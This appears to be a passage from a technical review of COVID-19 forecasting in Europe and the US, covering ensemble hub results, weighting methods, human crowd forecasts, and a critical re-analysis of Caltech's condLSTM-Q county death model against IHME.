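Like IHME's team and the US hub's organisers, the organisers in Karlsruhe evaluated their own forecasts, but they deposited their protocol in a public registry on 8 October 2020, four days before the study began. This made it harder to pick a flattering score or ensemble afterwards. The protocol named the median of the submitted forecasts as the main ensemble and included a last-value baseline. A team that skipped a week received the worst score any other team got for the same target, so no team could gain by skipping a difficult week.

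*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) reports results for the ten weeks to 19 December 2020, during the second wave in both countries. Thirteen teams took part, using methods that ranged from agent-based models, which simulate individual people, to human judgement. Forecasts were due on Tuesday and the target weeks ended on Saturday, so "two weeks ahead" meant about 12 days.

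The table gives the average weighted interval score (WIS, lower is better):

| | Ensemble, one week | Baseline, one week | Ensemble, two weeks | Baseline, two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German cases | 8,094 | 12,998 | 25,017 | 25,543 |
| Polish cases | 8,862 | 18,119 | 24,620 | 35,107 |
| German deaths | 135 | 263 | 216 | 510 |
| Polish deaths | 148 | 275 | 289 | 529 |

One week ahead, the ensemble's error was 38 to 51% below the baseline's. Two weeks ahead, its advantage was still large for deaths, smaller for Polish cases, and only 2% for German cases. The ensemble's central two-week forecasts of German cases were worse than the baseline's, with an average error of 37,620 cases compared with 32,690.

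The result for German deaths is less impressive than it looks, because deaths rose steadily for most of the study and made the last-value baseline easy to beat. The organisers later added a second baseline that continued the most recent rate of growth. It scored 134 one week ahead and 246 two weeks ahead, so the ensemble was no better at one week and only 12% better at two. In Poland, where the wave peaked and then fell, this second baseline did much worse than the last-value baseline, scoring 702 for deaths two weeks ahead.

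Pooling did not always beat the best single model. A German compartmental model, Epi1Ger, had lower errors for German cases at both horizons, and a Polish agent-based model, MOCOS, did slightly better for Polish deaths.

### When the rules changed

The poor case forecasts for Germany came mostly from a few weeks in November. The country entered a partial lockdown at the start of the month and tightened its criteria for testing on 11 November. Reported cases levelled off, but most models and the ensemble predicted that the earlier rise would continue. The baseline always predicts a plateau, and German cases were on a plateau for roughly half of the study period.

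Many models did not explicitly represent restrictions, so their forecasts could reflect the effect only once it appeared in the data. The human forecasters, who could read about the lockdown, adapted quickly. But so did Epi1Ger and another model, EpiNow2, which did not account for restrictions, so knowing about the lockdown cannot be the whole explanation.

The organisers had expected this problem. They judged that case forecasts more than two weeks ahead depended too much on decisions governments had not yet made, and that autumn they limited the default view of their website to two weeks. The US hub did not shorten its official case forecasts until September 2021.

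Death forecasts were wrong for a different reason. Total cases in Germany were flat until early December, but cases among the oldest people kept rising. Most models did not account for age, so they forecast too few deaths.

Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022), in *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, continued the study from January to April 2021, when restrictions were much steadier. The ensemble's error in forecasting cases two weeks ahead was 27% lower than the baseline's in Germany and 28% lower in Poland. The reduction in Germany had been 2% in the autumn, which suggests that much of the autumn's failure came from the change in rules, though the shape of the epidemic also differed.

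Most models still missed the turning points. In late February the more transmissible Alpha variant reversed the decline in German cases, and only two teams modelled it explicitly, both from 1 March. One of them, Karlen-pypm, went from the most optimistic forecast to the most pessimistic when it added Alpha. In Poland, MOCOS and a second agent-based model predicted the April peak well, while most others forecast a continued rise. The teams behind these two models said they had anticipated the restrictions of 27 March and allowed for possible seasonal effects. MOCOS's two-week score for Polish cases was 11,380, against 16,241 for the ensemble.

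The follow-up also scored IHME's published death forecasts. The figures are average absolute errors in weekly deaths:

| | IHME | Ensemble | Last-value baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, one week | 516 | 232 | 411 |
| Germany, two weeks | 656 | 376 | 780 |
| Poland, one week | 374 | 162 | 258 |
| Poland, two weeks | 520 | 193 | 416 |

IHME beat persistence in only one of the four comparisons, though it had clearly beaten it in the United States. IHME may have done worse here partly because it did not submit to this hub. The organisers instead used its most recent public forecast, which could be based on older data than the other teams had. The sample is also small, covering twelve weeks in two countries.

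### Thirty-two countries

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the European Union's counterpart to CDC, funded the larger hub. In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023), the hub's organisers compared 29 models with the pooled forecast over a year, from March 2021 to March 2022.

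The ensemble's median relative WIS was 0.71, and the middle half of its scores lay between 0.61 and 0.88. The individual models had a median of 1.04, so a typical model in a typical country did slightly worse than persistence. The ensemble beat 83% of the models' scores for cases and 91% for deaths. As in the United States, its performance worsened less at longer horizons for deaths than for cases. Its median relative WIS rose from 0.69 one week ahead to 0.76 four weeks ahead for deaths, and from 0.62 to 0.90 for cases.

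These results come from fairly clean data, because Sherratt and colleagues dropped forecasts made around any count that the authorities later revised by more than 5%.

The European hub began by averaging the forecasts and switched to the median in July 2021, a year after the US hub, because a few absurd submissions had made the averaged intervals extremely wide. Afterwards, the organisers recalculated the whole year with four ways of pooling. Their weighted versions gave each model a weight proportional to 1 divided by its relative WIS. The table shows the average ratio of each method's score to the baseline's:

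| | Plain mean | Weighted mean | Plain median | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, one week | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cases, four weeks | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Deaths, one week | 1.81 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Deaths, four weeks | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Weighting improved the mean for deaths one week ahead from much worse than the baseline to much better. It did not improve the median at that horizon and made it slightly worse at four weeks. This is probably because weights reduce the influence of models with terrible past scores, and a median already provides some of that protection, since it doesn't depend on how far out an extreme forecast lies.

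### People against models

A team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine supplied the human forecasts in the German-Polish hub and described its method in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022). Participants used a web page that showed past counts and other data, such as the number of tests. They set a central value and a range for each of the next four weeks, and the team averaged their answers into a "crowd forecast".

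The team also submitted two models of its own. A "renewal" model estimated the current reproduction number from recent counts and assumed that it would stay constant. A "convolution" model forecast deaths by applying a delay and a fatality ratio to reported cases. The table gives each method's two-week WIS divided by that of an ensemble of all the other teams' models:

| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
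| Crowd forecast | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | none | 1.22 |

People were better than the pooled models at forecasting cases and worse at forecasting deaths. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people can foresee changes that are hard to model, such as the effect of a lockdown, but have a poor intuition for how deaths follow from cases. The renewal model, which ignored cases and projected deaths from earlier deaths, did worst of all at forecasting deaths. This supports the second half of their explanation.

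The crowd was also badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals for cases contained only 55% of outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead.

The crowd was small. Thirty-two people took part, 17 of whom described themselves as experts, and a typical forecast combined six people's answers. Most participants forecast only once, and the only two who took part every week also co-wrote the paper. The study shows that a few interested people, mostly recruited among London epidemiologists, could beat a pool of about five models on cases for 21 weeks. Generalising much further would be risky.

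The convolution model was less accurate than the existing ensemble, yet adding it would have improved the ensemble's death forecasts. A poor forecast can improve a median ensemble if it falls on the same side of the median as the outcome. Suppose five models forecast 80, 95, 100, 110 and 130 deaths, and the outcome is 120. Adding a sixth forecast of 400 moves the median from 100 to 105, closer to the outcome, but moves the mean from 103 to about 153, well past it.

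### How past scores become weights

A trained ensemble uses past scores to choose or weight its models, while an untrained one treats them all alike. Alongside its median ensemble, the Karlsruhe hub tried a simple trained one that weighted each model by the inverse of its average WIS on a few recent forecasts. The weighted ensemble did better than the plain median in three of the eight national comparisons of two-week forecasts (cases and deaths, two countries, two study periods), worse in four and practically the same in one.

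Ray and colleagues built a more refined version for the US hub. If rₘ is a model's relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks, its weight is

wₘ = exp(−θrₘ) / Σ exp(−θrⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the models in the pool. The number θ controls how strongly the weights favour good scores. For three models with relative WIS of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the weights are:

| Relative WIS | θ = 0 | θ = 5 | θ = 10 |
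|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 33% | 67% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 24% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 33% | 9% | 2% |

Every week, a program tried many values of θ and kept the one that would have given the pooled forecast the best score over those 12 weeks. The version the team tested used only the ten models with the best recent scores.

To take a weighted median, one sorts the forecasts from low to high and adds up their weights until they reach half the total. If one model has more than half the weight, as at θ = 5 above, the pooled forecast is essentially that model's forecast, and the median no longer protects against that model's errors as it normally would.

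While the team was developing these methods, from July 2020 to April 2021, the trained ensembles beat the untrained ones for both cases and deaths. The team then fixed its choices and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The trained ensembles still did better for deaths, but they now did worse for cases. The weighted median's average WIS for state-level cases was about 2,400 higher than the plain median's.

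For deaths, the trained ensemble gave much of the weight to Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes, which kept performing well, and it beat the plain median in nearly every week.

For cases, it had relied on LNQ-ens1, which left the hub in June 2021. The weight then shifted towards Karlen-pypm. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. A few weeks later, it was still predicting growth as the wave receded, and its score was the worst. Its weight, based on the previous 12 weeks, rose just as the model began to fail. The same thing happened in January 2022 with JHUAPL-Bucky, one of the few models to predict the rise of Omicron.

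The team reduced the damage by capping the weight of any one model. In a test on past forecasts, a cap of 20 or 30% greatly improved the trained case forecasts, mostly near the peaks of waves. The hub adopted a 30% cap that month. The team chose this cap after seeing the failures, so the test is weaker evidence than the results from the fixed methods.

In Europe, the trained ensembles did worse than the plain median for deaths as well as cases. Ray and colleagues think missing forecasts caused this. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so an ensemble of the ten best models overall often had far fewer than ten forecasts to combine for a given country.

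### Most of the gain comes from the first four models

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, tested how the number of models affects an ensemble's performance. They used forecasts for the five European countries with the most submissions (Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France) from 52 weekly forecast dates between March 2021 and March 2022. For each country, and separately for cases and deaths, they built every possible ensemble of two models, three models, and so on. A pool of 12 models, for example, yields 495 different ensembles of four.

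Becker and colleagues included a model only if it had forecasts for at least half of the dates, and a combination only if all its models had forecasts for the same dates at least half of the time. They took the median of each combination's forecasts and compared it with the median of all the models available that week, using the pairwise method that the hubs use to calculate relative WIS.

Larger ensembles were generally better. The biggest improvement usually came from increasing the number of models from two to four, after which the gains levelled off or became gradual. For some series, including Polish deaths, adding more models still brought moderate gains. With few exceptions, ensembles of four or more models beat the persistence baseline. In *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024) had similarly found from US influenza and COVID-19 forecasts that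 an ensemble needs more than three models to be reliably accurate, and that each further model adds less.

Basic statistics predicts a curve of this shape. Suppose k models are equally good, each with errors of variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The second term shrinks as k grows, but the first is the error that the models share, which pooling can't remove. If ρ is 0.5, pooling two models cuts the variance to 75% of a single model's, four to 62.5%, and eight to about 56%. Adding more models can never cut it below 50%. Whatever the correlation, four models achieve three-quarters of the reduction that pooling can bring. This is only a rough guide, because real models are not equally good and the hubs used medians, but it fits what Becker and colleagues found.

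Larger ensembles also varied less in quality. With two or three models, quality depended a lot on which models were chosen. Some of this reduction in spread is automatic, since any two ensembles of eight from a pool of ten must share at least six models. But the spread also narrowed with size among small ensembles, many of which had no models in common.

Some small ensembles did beat the full pool, but they are hard to identify before the outcomes are known. Becker and colleagues simulated choosing models in advance by selecting, on each date, the 3, 5, 8 or 10 with the best scores over the previous four weeks. They pooled these by mean and by median, with and without further weights. Averaged across countries, nearly all versions scored about the same as the median of the full pool. Selection did more harm for deaths than for cases, and it brought a clear gain only for Polish cases. They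 found nothing distinctive about the models selected there and suspect the gain was due to chance.

### Does variety help?

A pool of different kinds of model ought to be better than a pool of near-copies. For an average of forecasts there is even an exact formula. If f̄ is the average of the forecasts fᵢ and y is the outcome,

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The last term measures how much the models disagree. Suppose two models forecast 80 and 140 and the outcome is 100. Their squared errors are 400 and 1,600, which average 1,000. Each forecast is 30 away from their mean of 110, so the disagreement term is 30² = 900, and the pooled squared error is 1,000 − 900 = 100.

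Whenever the models disagree, the squared error of the pooled forecast is therefore lower than the models' average squared error. But adding a model that disagrees with the others does not always improve the pool. The model may differ because it is wrong, which raises the average squared error as well as the disagreement.

Becker and colleagues tested whether more varied ensembles were more accurate. They compared ensembles made up of a single type of model (mechanistic, semi-mechanistic or statistical) with mixed ones, and they measured how far apart the models' forecasts were. Neither measure of variety was clearly related to accuracy, but they had few single-type ensembles and could have missed a modest benefit. Two models of different types may also make similar errors if both use the same case counts and continue the same trend.

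The type of model also made little difference to the accuracy of individual models. Sherratt, Grah and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy*, analysed 181,851 predictions that 47 models made for the European hub over two years. Average scores differed between types of model, but little systematic difference remained once the researchers adjusted for country, date, horizon and the state of the epidemic. They adjusted for these because teams had forecast different countries and periods, some much harder than others.

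Models built for one country did slightly better than those that covered several. The evidence was weak, but it is consistent with the success of the Polish agent-based models in April 2021. Specialisation may also be a proxy for other advantages, such as a team's knowledge of local holidays, testing rules and backlogs.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have long observed that equal weights usually match or beat weights based on past performance, even though equal weighting gives a model with a poor record as much influence as one with a good record. They call this the forecast combination puzzle.

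The usual explanation is that weights are estimates, and bad estimates cost more than good ones gain. Take two unbiased models whose errors are independent, with variances of 1 and 1.5. If the first gets weight w, the variance of the pooled error is

w² + 1.5(1 − w)²

The best weight is 0.6, which gives an error variance of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, so even perfect knowledge of the models' quality would reduce the variance by only 4%. A weight of 0.4 or 0.8 gives 0.70, which is clearly worse than equal weights. To improve on a simple average, the estimated weight has to fall between 0.5 and 0.7, and an estimate based on only a few weeks of scores could easily fall outside that range.

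More data would solve that problem if the models' relative quality stayed the same, but in the hubs it changed. Ray and colleagues calculated in hindsight the best weights for each week and found that they were only weakly related to the next week's. Teams also kept changing their models. A short record of scores is too noisy, but a longer one includes scores from an earlier phase of the epidemic or an earlier version of the model.

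Deaths in the United States were an exception because a few models stayed ahead for many months. Ray and colleagues suggest that weights could change with the state of the epidemic, so that models that do well in upswings count for more when cases start to rise. Simulations give this idea some support. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) ran 14 models on 324 artificial epidemics and found that the models' accuracy depended on how fast the disease was spreading at the time. But a hub would need records from several waves to learn such a pattern, and few models took part for that long.

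### Small pools of volunteers

Becker and colleagues advise organisers to collect about four to six models and take the plain median. This advice depends on the models that volunteers submitted, which included no near-identical models and none that was clearly poor throughout. Six versions of one model would be little better than one, and if several models were consistently bad, selecting by past scores might well help.

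The pools also changed in size from week to week. Choosing the best five models excludes ten from a pool of 15 but only the worst one from a pool of six. For deaths, teams with worse recent scores were slightly more likely to be missing the following week, so these absences already filtered the pool a little by performance.

The five countries had the most models. When Becker and colleagues repeated the selection test in countries with smaller pools, choosing the recent best performers looked even less attractive. Organisers in those countries would probably gain more from recruiting a fourth or fifth team than from any formula for weighting the first three.

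## The Caltech neural network for county deaths and its comparison with IHME

None of the hubs scored forecasts of deaths in individual US counties. In the spring of 2020, a class at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) held a contest to forecast county deaths, and one entry was a neural network called condLSTM-Q. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2020), who built it, compared it with IHME's model in a preprint, *condLSTM-Q*, and judged it comparable or slightly better. Because IHME forecast whole states, they had to convert their county forecasts before comparing the two.

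### A class contest

Yaser Abu-Mostafa, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science, planned to have his spring machine-learning class, CS156, build a film recommendation system. On 19 March a student, Alexander Zlokapa, suggested working on the pandemic instead. The class already had 80 students, and another 70 joined when they heard of the change, according to Caltech's *Students Use AI for a Better COVID-19 Prediction Model*. They competed in teams of up to four through April and May, and about 40 teams produced a workable model.

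Each team had to forecast the daily deaths that the New York Times would report for every county over the next two weeks. A forecast consisted of nine quantiles, from 10% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points. The score was the average pinball loss over all quantiles, counties and days.

Abu-Mostafa wanted forecasts precise enough for policymakers to use. He gave as a useless example a prominent model's prediction that Georgia, which had 590 intensive-care beds available in April, would need between 424 and 1,928. A narrower range would have helped only if it contained the actual number, and pinball loss penalises narrow ranges that miss.

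After the class ended, Abu-Mostafa asked public health officials what they needed. He learned that they could use death forecasts only about three or four days ahead and would have preferred forecasts of infections up to a month ahead. The contest's two-week death forecasts were a good exercise but not quite what officials wanted.

### Fifty fixed features and eight time series

Jo and colleagues gave their network 50 single-value features and eight daily series for each of 3,114 counties. The single-value features included population, age distribution, economic output (GDP), Medicare coverage, death rates from various diseases, and three policies: emergency declarations, stay-at-home orders and business closures. The daily series included new deaths, new cases, people's movements and the usual seasonal pattern of deaths from pneumonia and influenza.

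Treating policies as fixed is odd, because states were lifting restrictions while the team was building the network. A reopening could affect the forecast only through changes in movement, cases and deaths.

An LSTM carries two sets of numbers forward from one day to the next: a cell state c, which serves as its longer memory, and a hidden state h, which it also uses for its output. In the standard design, the update on day t is

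c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)  
h(t) = o(t) × tanh(c(t))

The network calculates f, i, o and g from each day's inputs and the previous day's hidden state. The first three are "gates" between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory to keep (f), how much of the new information g to add (i), and how much of the result to pass on (o).

An ordinary LSTM starts with a hidden state of zeros or random noise. The "cond" in condLSTM-Q stands for "conditional" and means that the starting state depends on the county. In its simplest form, the calculation is

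h(0) = W × s + b

where s is the list of 50 fixed features, and W and b are numbers that the network learns during training. Two counties with identical figures for the past week can therefore get different forecasts, because the network starts from a different state for each.

The LSTM then takes seven days of the eight series as input, and nine parallel output layers, one for each quantile, turn its output into forecasts for the next 14 days. That makes 126 numbers per county, or about 392,000 for the country. The team trained the whole model together to minimise the average pinball loss, the measure the contest used. The published design does not prevent the nine layers from producing quantiles in the wrong order, such as an 80% quantile below the 70% one, and the US hub would have rejected a file with that error.

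The seven-day history is short for forecasting deaths, because a death typically appears in the statistics about three weeks after the first symptoms. Many of the people whose deaths officials will report this week therefore became cases more than a week ago. The network's input leaves out those earlier case counts, although recent deaths make up for some of the missing information.

### How much data the network had

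To choose settings such as the size of the network, the team held back the last 21 days of data and trained on the rest. As of 4 August 2020, this left 136 days for training, from 1 March to 14 July. They chose 128 units for the LSTM and stopped training after 20 passes through the data, because the network began to overfit after 30.

Jo and colleagues report 316,224 training examples, but this must be a misprint. Each example needs seven days of history and 14 of outcomes, so a 136-day period yields 136 − 21 + 1 = 116 examples per county. Across 3,114 counties, that makes 361,224, so two digits were probably swapped.

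Even the correct number of examples overstates how much independent data the network had. Consecutive examples from one county share 20 of their 21 days, and neighbouring counties go through the same wave. The 136 days contain only six non-overlapping 21-day periods. Counties do add variety, since some were past their peak while others had barely begun their outbreaks. *Fine-grained forecasting of COVID-19 trends at the county level* later relied on the same advantage. It presents FIGI-Net, an LSTM that forecasts infections up to two weeks ahead, and argues that national and state datasets are too small for deep learning.

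### Does the starting state help?

The usual way to give an LSTM fixed information is to repeat it every day, as if a county's population were a time series that never changed. Jo and colleagues built such a version and compared it with their own. The table shows the average pinball loss (lower is better):

| Forecast period | Features repeated daily | condLSTM-Q | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May to 4 June 2020 | 0.115 | 0.0959 | 17% |
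| 5 to 18 June 2020 | 0.0994 | 0.0744 | 25% |

Across counties with more than 50 deaths, condLSTM-Q's losses were significantly lower than the other version's (p < 0.0005 in a test that compares the two models county by county). The difference was largest in New York, where condLSTM-Q forecast a decline while the other version still forecast a rise.

Jo and colleagues argue that constant values do not belong in a time series. The number of weights may also have mattered. With 128 units, using the 50 fixed features to set the starting state takes 50 × 128 = 6,400 weights. If the version that put them in the time series also had 128 units, it needed four times as many, because the features fed into all three gates and the new information g. With so few independent periods to learn from, the extra weights would have made overfitting more likely.

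The hubs could not run a controlled experiment like this one, which is good evidence that the starting state helped in those four weeks. But it covered only two periods, both while national deaths were declining. Jo and colleagues do not say whether they tuned the other version as carefully as their own, and they do not report repeated training runs, which would show how much the losses vary by chance. The p-value is also calculated as if counties were independent, though their errors in the same fortnight are related.

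They also count condLSTM-Q's narrower spread of predictions as an advantage for planning. The narrower range is an advantage only if outcomes fell inside it as often as predicted, and the paper reports no coverage figures to show this. The hubs found that overconfidence was one of the most common faults of COVID-19 models.

### What the network relied on

To find out which inputs mattered, Jo and colleagues shuffled one feature at a time and measured how much the loss rose. They moved fixed features from county to county, and also shuffled the time series across dates. If the forecasts get much worse when a feature is scrambled, the network was relying on it. They repeated each test ten times for three forecast periods:

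| Period in 2020 | Most important fixed features | Most important time series |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 28 May | GDP in 2015, GDP in 2016, heart disease mortality | Cases, then deaths |
| 15 to 28 July | Population, estimated mortality, GDP | Deaths and cases |
| 8 to 21 October | Population, estimated mortality, number eligible for Medicare | Deaths, then cases |

Fixed features mattered more in May, when the network had little other data to train on. The influenza season also ranked high in May and July but had almost no importance by October. The team had included it because they assumed COVID-19 would fade in summer, and the network may have stopped relying on it after training on data from the summer wave of 2020.

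Jo and colleagues go too far in suggesting that such results can identify risk factors that officials could act on. GDP, population and the number of people eligible for Medicare are all totals, so they are higher in populous counties, which also have more deaths. The researchers acknowledge that GDP is tied to population. Shuffling also gives unreliable rankings when features overlap. A county's GDP in 2015 is nearly the same as in 2016, so when one is shuffled the network can still use the other, and both may look less important than they are.

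In another test, the Caltech researchers raised or lowered one feature by three standard deviations in every county and added up the predicted deaths. Raising any of the leading features increased the total. But a few huge counties make the standard deviation of GDP very large, so lowering GDP by three standard deviations almost certainly makes it negative in most counties. No real county has a negative GDP, so we can learn little about real economies from those forecasts.

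*Ensemble Machine Learning Methods for Modeling COVID19 Deaths* (Bathwal, Tirumala and colleagues, 2020), by another team in the class, found instead that fixed features mattered much less than recent cases, deaths and movement, and that earlier case counts mattered most.

### The rest of the class

Bathwal and colleagues, who won the contest, trained about ten models, including an LSTM, random forests and a compartmental model, and combined them with a small neural network. Mann, Chevalier and colleagues (2020) used a much simpler method in *Forecasting the Spread of COVID-19 with Enhanced Linear Autoregression*. They fitted a straight-line relationship between a county's past and future counts, used only cases and deaths, and capped how fast the forecast could grow.

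Their results show how condLSTM-Q did on the task it was meant for, which the IHME comparison cannot. All the figures are average pinball losses for counties:

| Model | Forecast period in 2020 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Winning ensemble | 25 May to 4 June | 0.0896 |
| Winning team's own LSTM | 25 May to 4 June | 0.0907 |
| condLSTM-Q | 22 May to 4 June | 0.0959 |
| Linear model | 25 May to 3 June | 0.1032 |
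| LSTM with features repeated daily | 22 May to 4 June | 0.115 |
| Zero deaths everywhere | 25 May to 3 June | 0.1547 |

The dates differ by a few days, so the small differences near the top of the table mean little. The loss in the last row can be converted into deaths. If y people die and the forecast is zero, the pinball loss at level τ is τy. The nine levels average 0.5, so the average loss is y/2. A loss of 0.1547 therefore means that counties averaged about 0.31 deaths a day.

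The linear model's loss was a third lower than the zero forecast's. condLSTM-Q's loss was about 7% lower than the linear model's, a modest improvement for a neural network with 50 fixed features. A persistence forecast would have been a more informative baseline than zeros, but none of the three papers includes one.

Jo and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no county-level model with quantiles existed when they developed their prototype. They may be right, but every other team in the class was building one at the same time. The Berkeley group that supplied many of their county features was also forecasting county deaths by May 2020, in *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts*.

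### From counties to states

IHME gave one central forecast per state, while condLSTM-Q gave nine quantiles per county. To compare them, Jo and colleagues averaged each county's nine quantiles into a single number and added up the counties in each state. They matched the start of each two-week window to a date on which IHME had updated its model. They then calculated the root mean square error (RMSE) of both sets of state forecasts and of a control that predicted zero deaths in every state on every day.

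They averaged the quantiles to estimate the mean of each county's distribution. This makes sense for the next step, because the expected deaths in a state are the sum of the expected deaths in its counties. Medians can't be added this way. If a hundred counties each have a 30% chance of one death, every median is zero, but the expected total for the state is 30.

The average of nine quantiles only approximates the mean, and it leaves out the top tenth of the distribution. Suppose a county has an 8% chance of one death on a given day and otherwise has none. The expected number of deaths is 0.08, but all nine quantiles are zero, so their average is also zero. Two thousand such counties would together average 160 deaths a day, but a perfectly trained network would forecast none.

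Most counties were in roughly this position. In May, Mann and colleagues put 2,310 of their 2,938 counties in the group with the fewest deaths, about ten or fewer since the pandemic began. The conversion may therefore have pushed condLSTM-Q's state forecasts too low and made the model look less accurate than it was.

IHME may also have been at a disadvantage. Its staff needed time to run, check and publish a forecast, so the version they released on a given date may have used data several days old, although Jo and colleagues describe both models as having data up to the day before each window.

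### The ten windows

This table gives the RMSE for each window, in daily deaths per state. The last column shows how much higher or lower condLSTM-Q's error was than IHME's.

| Window starts (2020) | condLSTM-Q | IHME | Zeros | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 54.8 | 38.2 | 67.9 | +44% |
| 19 May | 18.4 | 20.8 | 38.0 | −12% |
| 3 June | 13.7 | 14.2 | 27.2 | −3% |
| 24 June | 74.2 | 74.3 | 77.6 | −0.2% |
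| 4 July | 16.3 | 14.8 | 28.9 | +10% |
| 18 July | 48.7 | 47.1 | 64.8 | +3% |
| 6 August | 32.9 | 33.7 | 55.4 | −2% |
| 21 August | 14.3 | 21.9 | 37.6 | −35% |
| 2 September | 16.3 | 18.9 | 34.3 | −14% |
| 18 September | 13.1 | 14.4 | 29.0 | −9% |
| Mean | 30.3 | 29.8 | 46.1 | |

condLSTM-Q did better in seven of the ten windows, yet its mean error was slightly higher than IHME's because it lost so badly on 4 May. Without that window, the means are 27.5 for condLSTM-Q and 28.9 for IHME.

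Jo and colleagues attribute the poor start to a lack of training data, which is plausible. On 4 May the network had about nine weeks of data, mostly from the first rise. But a new epidemic always starts with little data, and that is when officials most need forecasts. Excluding the window fairly shows how the network performed once it had enough data, but not how useful it would have been in the spring.

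The ranking also depends on the averaging method. The arithmetic mean gives the most weight to the windows with the largest errors. The geometric mean of the ten ratios between the two models' errors weights every window equally, and by that measure condLSTM-Q is about 4% ahead even with 4 May included.

Neither result is firm, because there are so few windows. If the models were equally good and each window were a coin toss, a given model would win at least seven of ten about 17% of the time. The windows starting on 24 June and 4 July also share four days, so they are not fully independent. Jo and colleagues mainly use the word "comparable", which fits these figures well. Their "slightly better" may be true, but the figures don't establish it.

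The comparison was fair in at least one respect, because it tested condLSTM-Q against improved versions of IHME's model. IHME had dropped its pure bell curve by 4 May, and the comparison used its hybrid model in the first two windows and its spline model in the other eight.

### One day in June

In the window starting 24 June, both models did barely better than a forecast of all zeros. Jo and colleagues attribute this to a bulk correction in the Times data, which they say occurred on 24 June and involved about 20,000 deaths.

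The zero control shows that this number is far too high. When the forecast is zero, each error equals the number of deaths. An RMSE of 77.6 over 700 state-days (50 states for 14 days) therefore means that the squared daily deaths add up to 77.6² × 700, or about 4.2 million. If 20,000 deaths had appeared in one day, that day alone would have added at least 50 × 400² = 8 million, because the sum is smallest when the deaths are spread evenly, at 400 per state.

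The correction was almost certainly New Jersey's. On 25 June the state added 1,854 probable deaths, after officials reviewed thousands of death certificates to find people who were never tested but had probably died of COVID-19 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). These deaths made up about 14% of the state's total toll (Associated Press, *New Jersey adds nearly 1,900 suspected COVID-19 deaths*). The square of 1,854 is about 3.4 million, which accounts for most of the 4.2 million. Jo and colleagues' figure of 20,000 is probably a typo for 2,000.

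Neither model could have predicted when New Jersey would finish reviewing its death certificates. A model that missed those 1,854 deaths but forecast everything else perfectly would still have an RMSE of √(1,854²/700), or about 70. condLSTM-Q's narrow win in this window, 74.2 against 74.3, is therefore almost no evidence of better forecasting. Without that win, condLSTM-Q has six wins in nine.

The window from 18 July probably has a milder form of the same problem, since Texas changed how it counted deaths late that month. Jo and colleagues attribute several jumps in their county errors between June and August to such corrections. Bathwal and colleagues dealt with batches of late reports by spreading the deaths evenly over the days since the previous batch. This gives a model cleaner training data but does not make the next correction easier to predict.

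### Which windows were a real test?

Jo and colleagues froze the network's design in mid-June and afterwards only retrained it on new data. They offer its later results as evidence of robustness. The first three windows began before the freeze, so they do not test the frozen design. condLSTM-Q won five of the seven windows that began after the freeze.

The tuning date makes even some of those seven less clear. The settings in the paper come from data up to 4 August. The team may have chosen the same settings in June and only updated the description, but they do not say so. If they chose them in August, they could already have seen the outcomes of every window up to the one from 18 July, which falls entirely within the three weeks they held back for tuning.

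That leaves four windows, from 6 August to 18 September, that pass on either reading. condLSTM-Q won all four, with a mean RMSE of 19.2 against IHME's 22.2. This is the best evidence for condLSTM-Q, and it is stronger than the overall average suggests. If the models were equally good, condLSTM-Q would still win all four by chance one time in 16. All four windows also came from the same phase of the epidemic, when the summer wave was at its peak or receding.

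Jo and colleagues also do not say whether each run of the network used the Times counts as first published or as later revised. They deposited their model, whereas hub teams deposited their forecasts in advance.

### Beating zeros

The zero control, which predicts no deaths, is easy to beat in state forecasts because states like California and Texas reported deaths nearly every day that summer. Both models' errors rose and fell with the control's. Jo and colleagues took this as a sign that both models had missed some of the variation, but a simpler explanation is that all three errors rise when more people die or when a state clears a backlog, even if the models are no worse than before.

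The same effect complicates their claim that the network improved as it got more data. Its error fell from 54.8 to 13.7 between the windows of 4 May and 3 June, but the zero forecast's error also fell, from 67.9 to 27.2. The network did improve relative to the zero forecast, from 81% of that forecast's error to about 50%, and much of the rest of the decline came from the fall in deaths.

For single counties, a forecast of zero deaths is harder to beat, because most counties report no deaths on most days. In the first half of August, Mann and colleagues' linear model had a higher RMSE than the all-zero forecast (4.21 against 3.27) but a lower pinball loss.

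A better baseline for states would have repeated the average of the last seven days. Such a baseline can be hard to beat. *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting* compared 58 of the US hub's death models with a constant forecast over about a year. One week ahead, the constant forecast beat every type of model on average, though several individual models did better. Many models beat it at longer horizons. The one-week result is relevant to condLSTM-Q because half of each of its windows lay within the first week.

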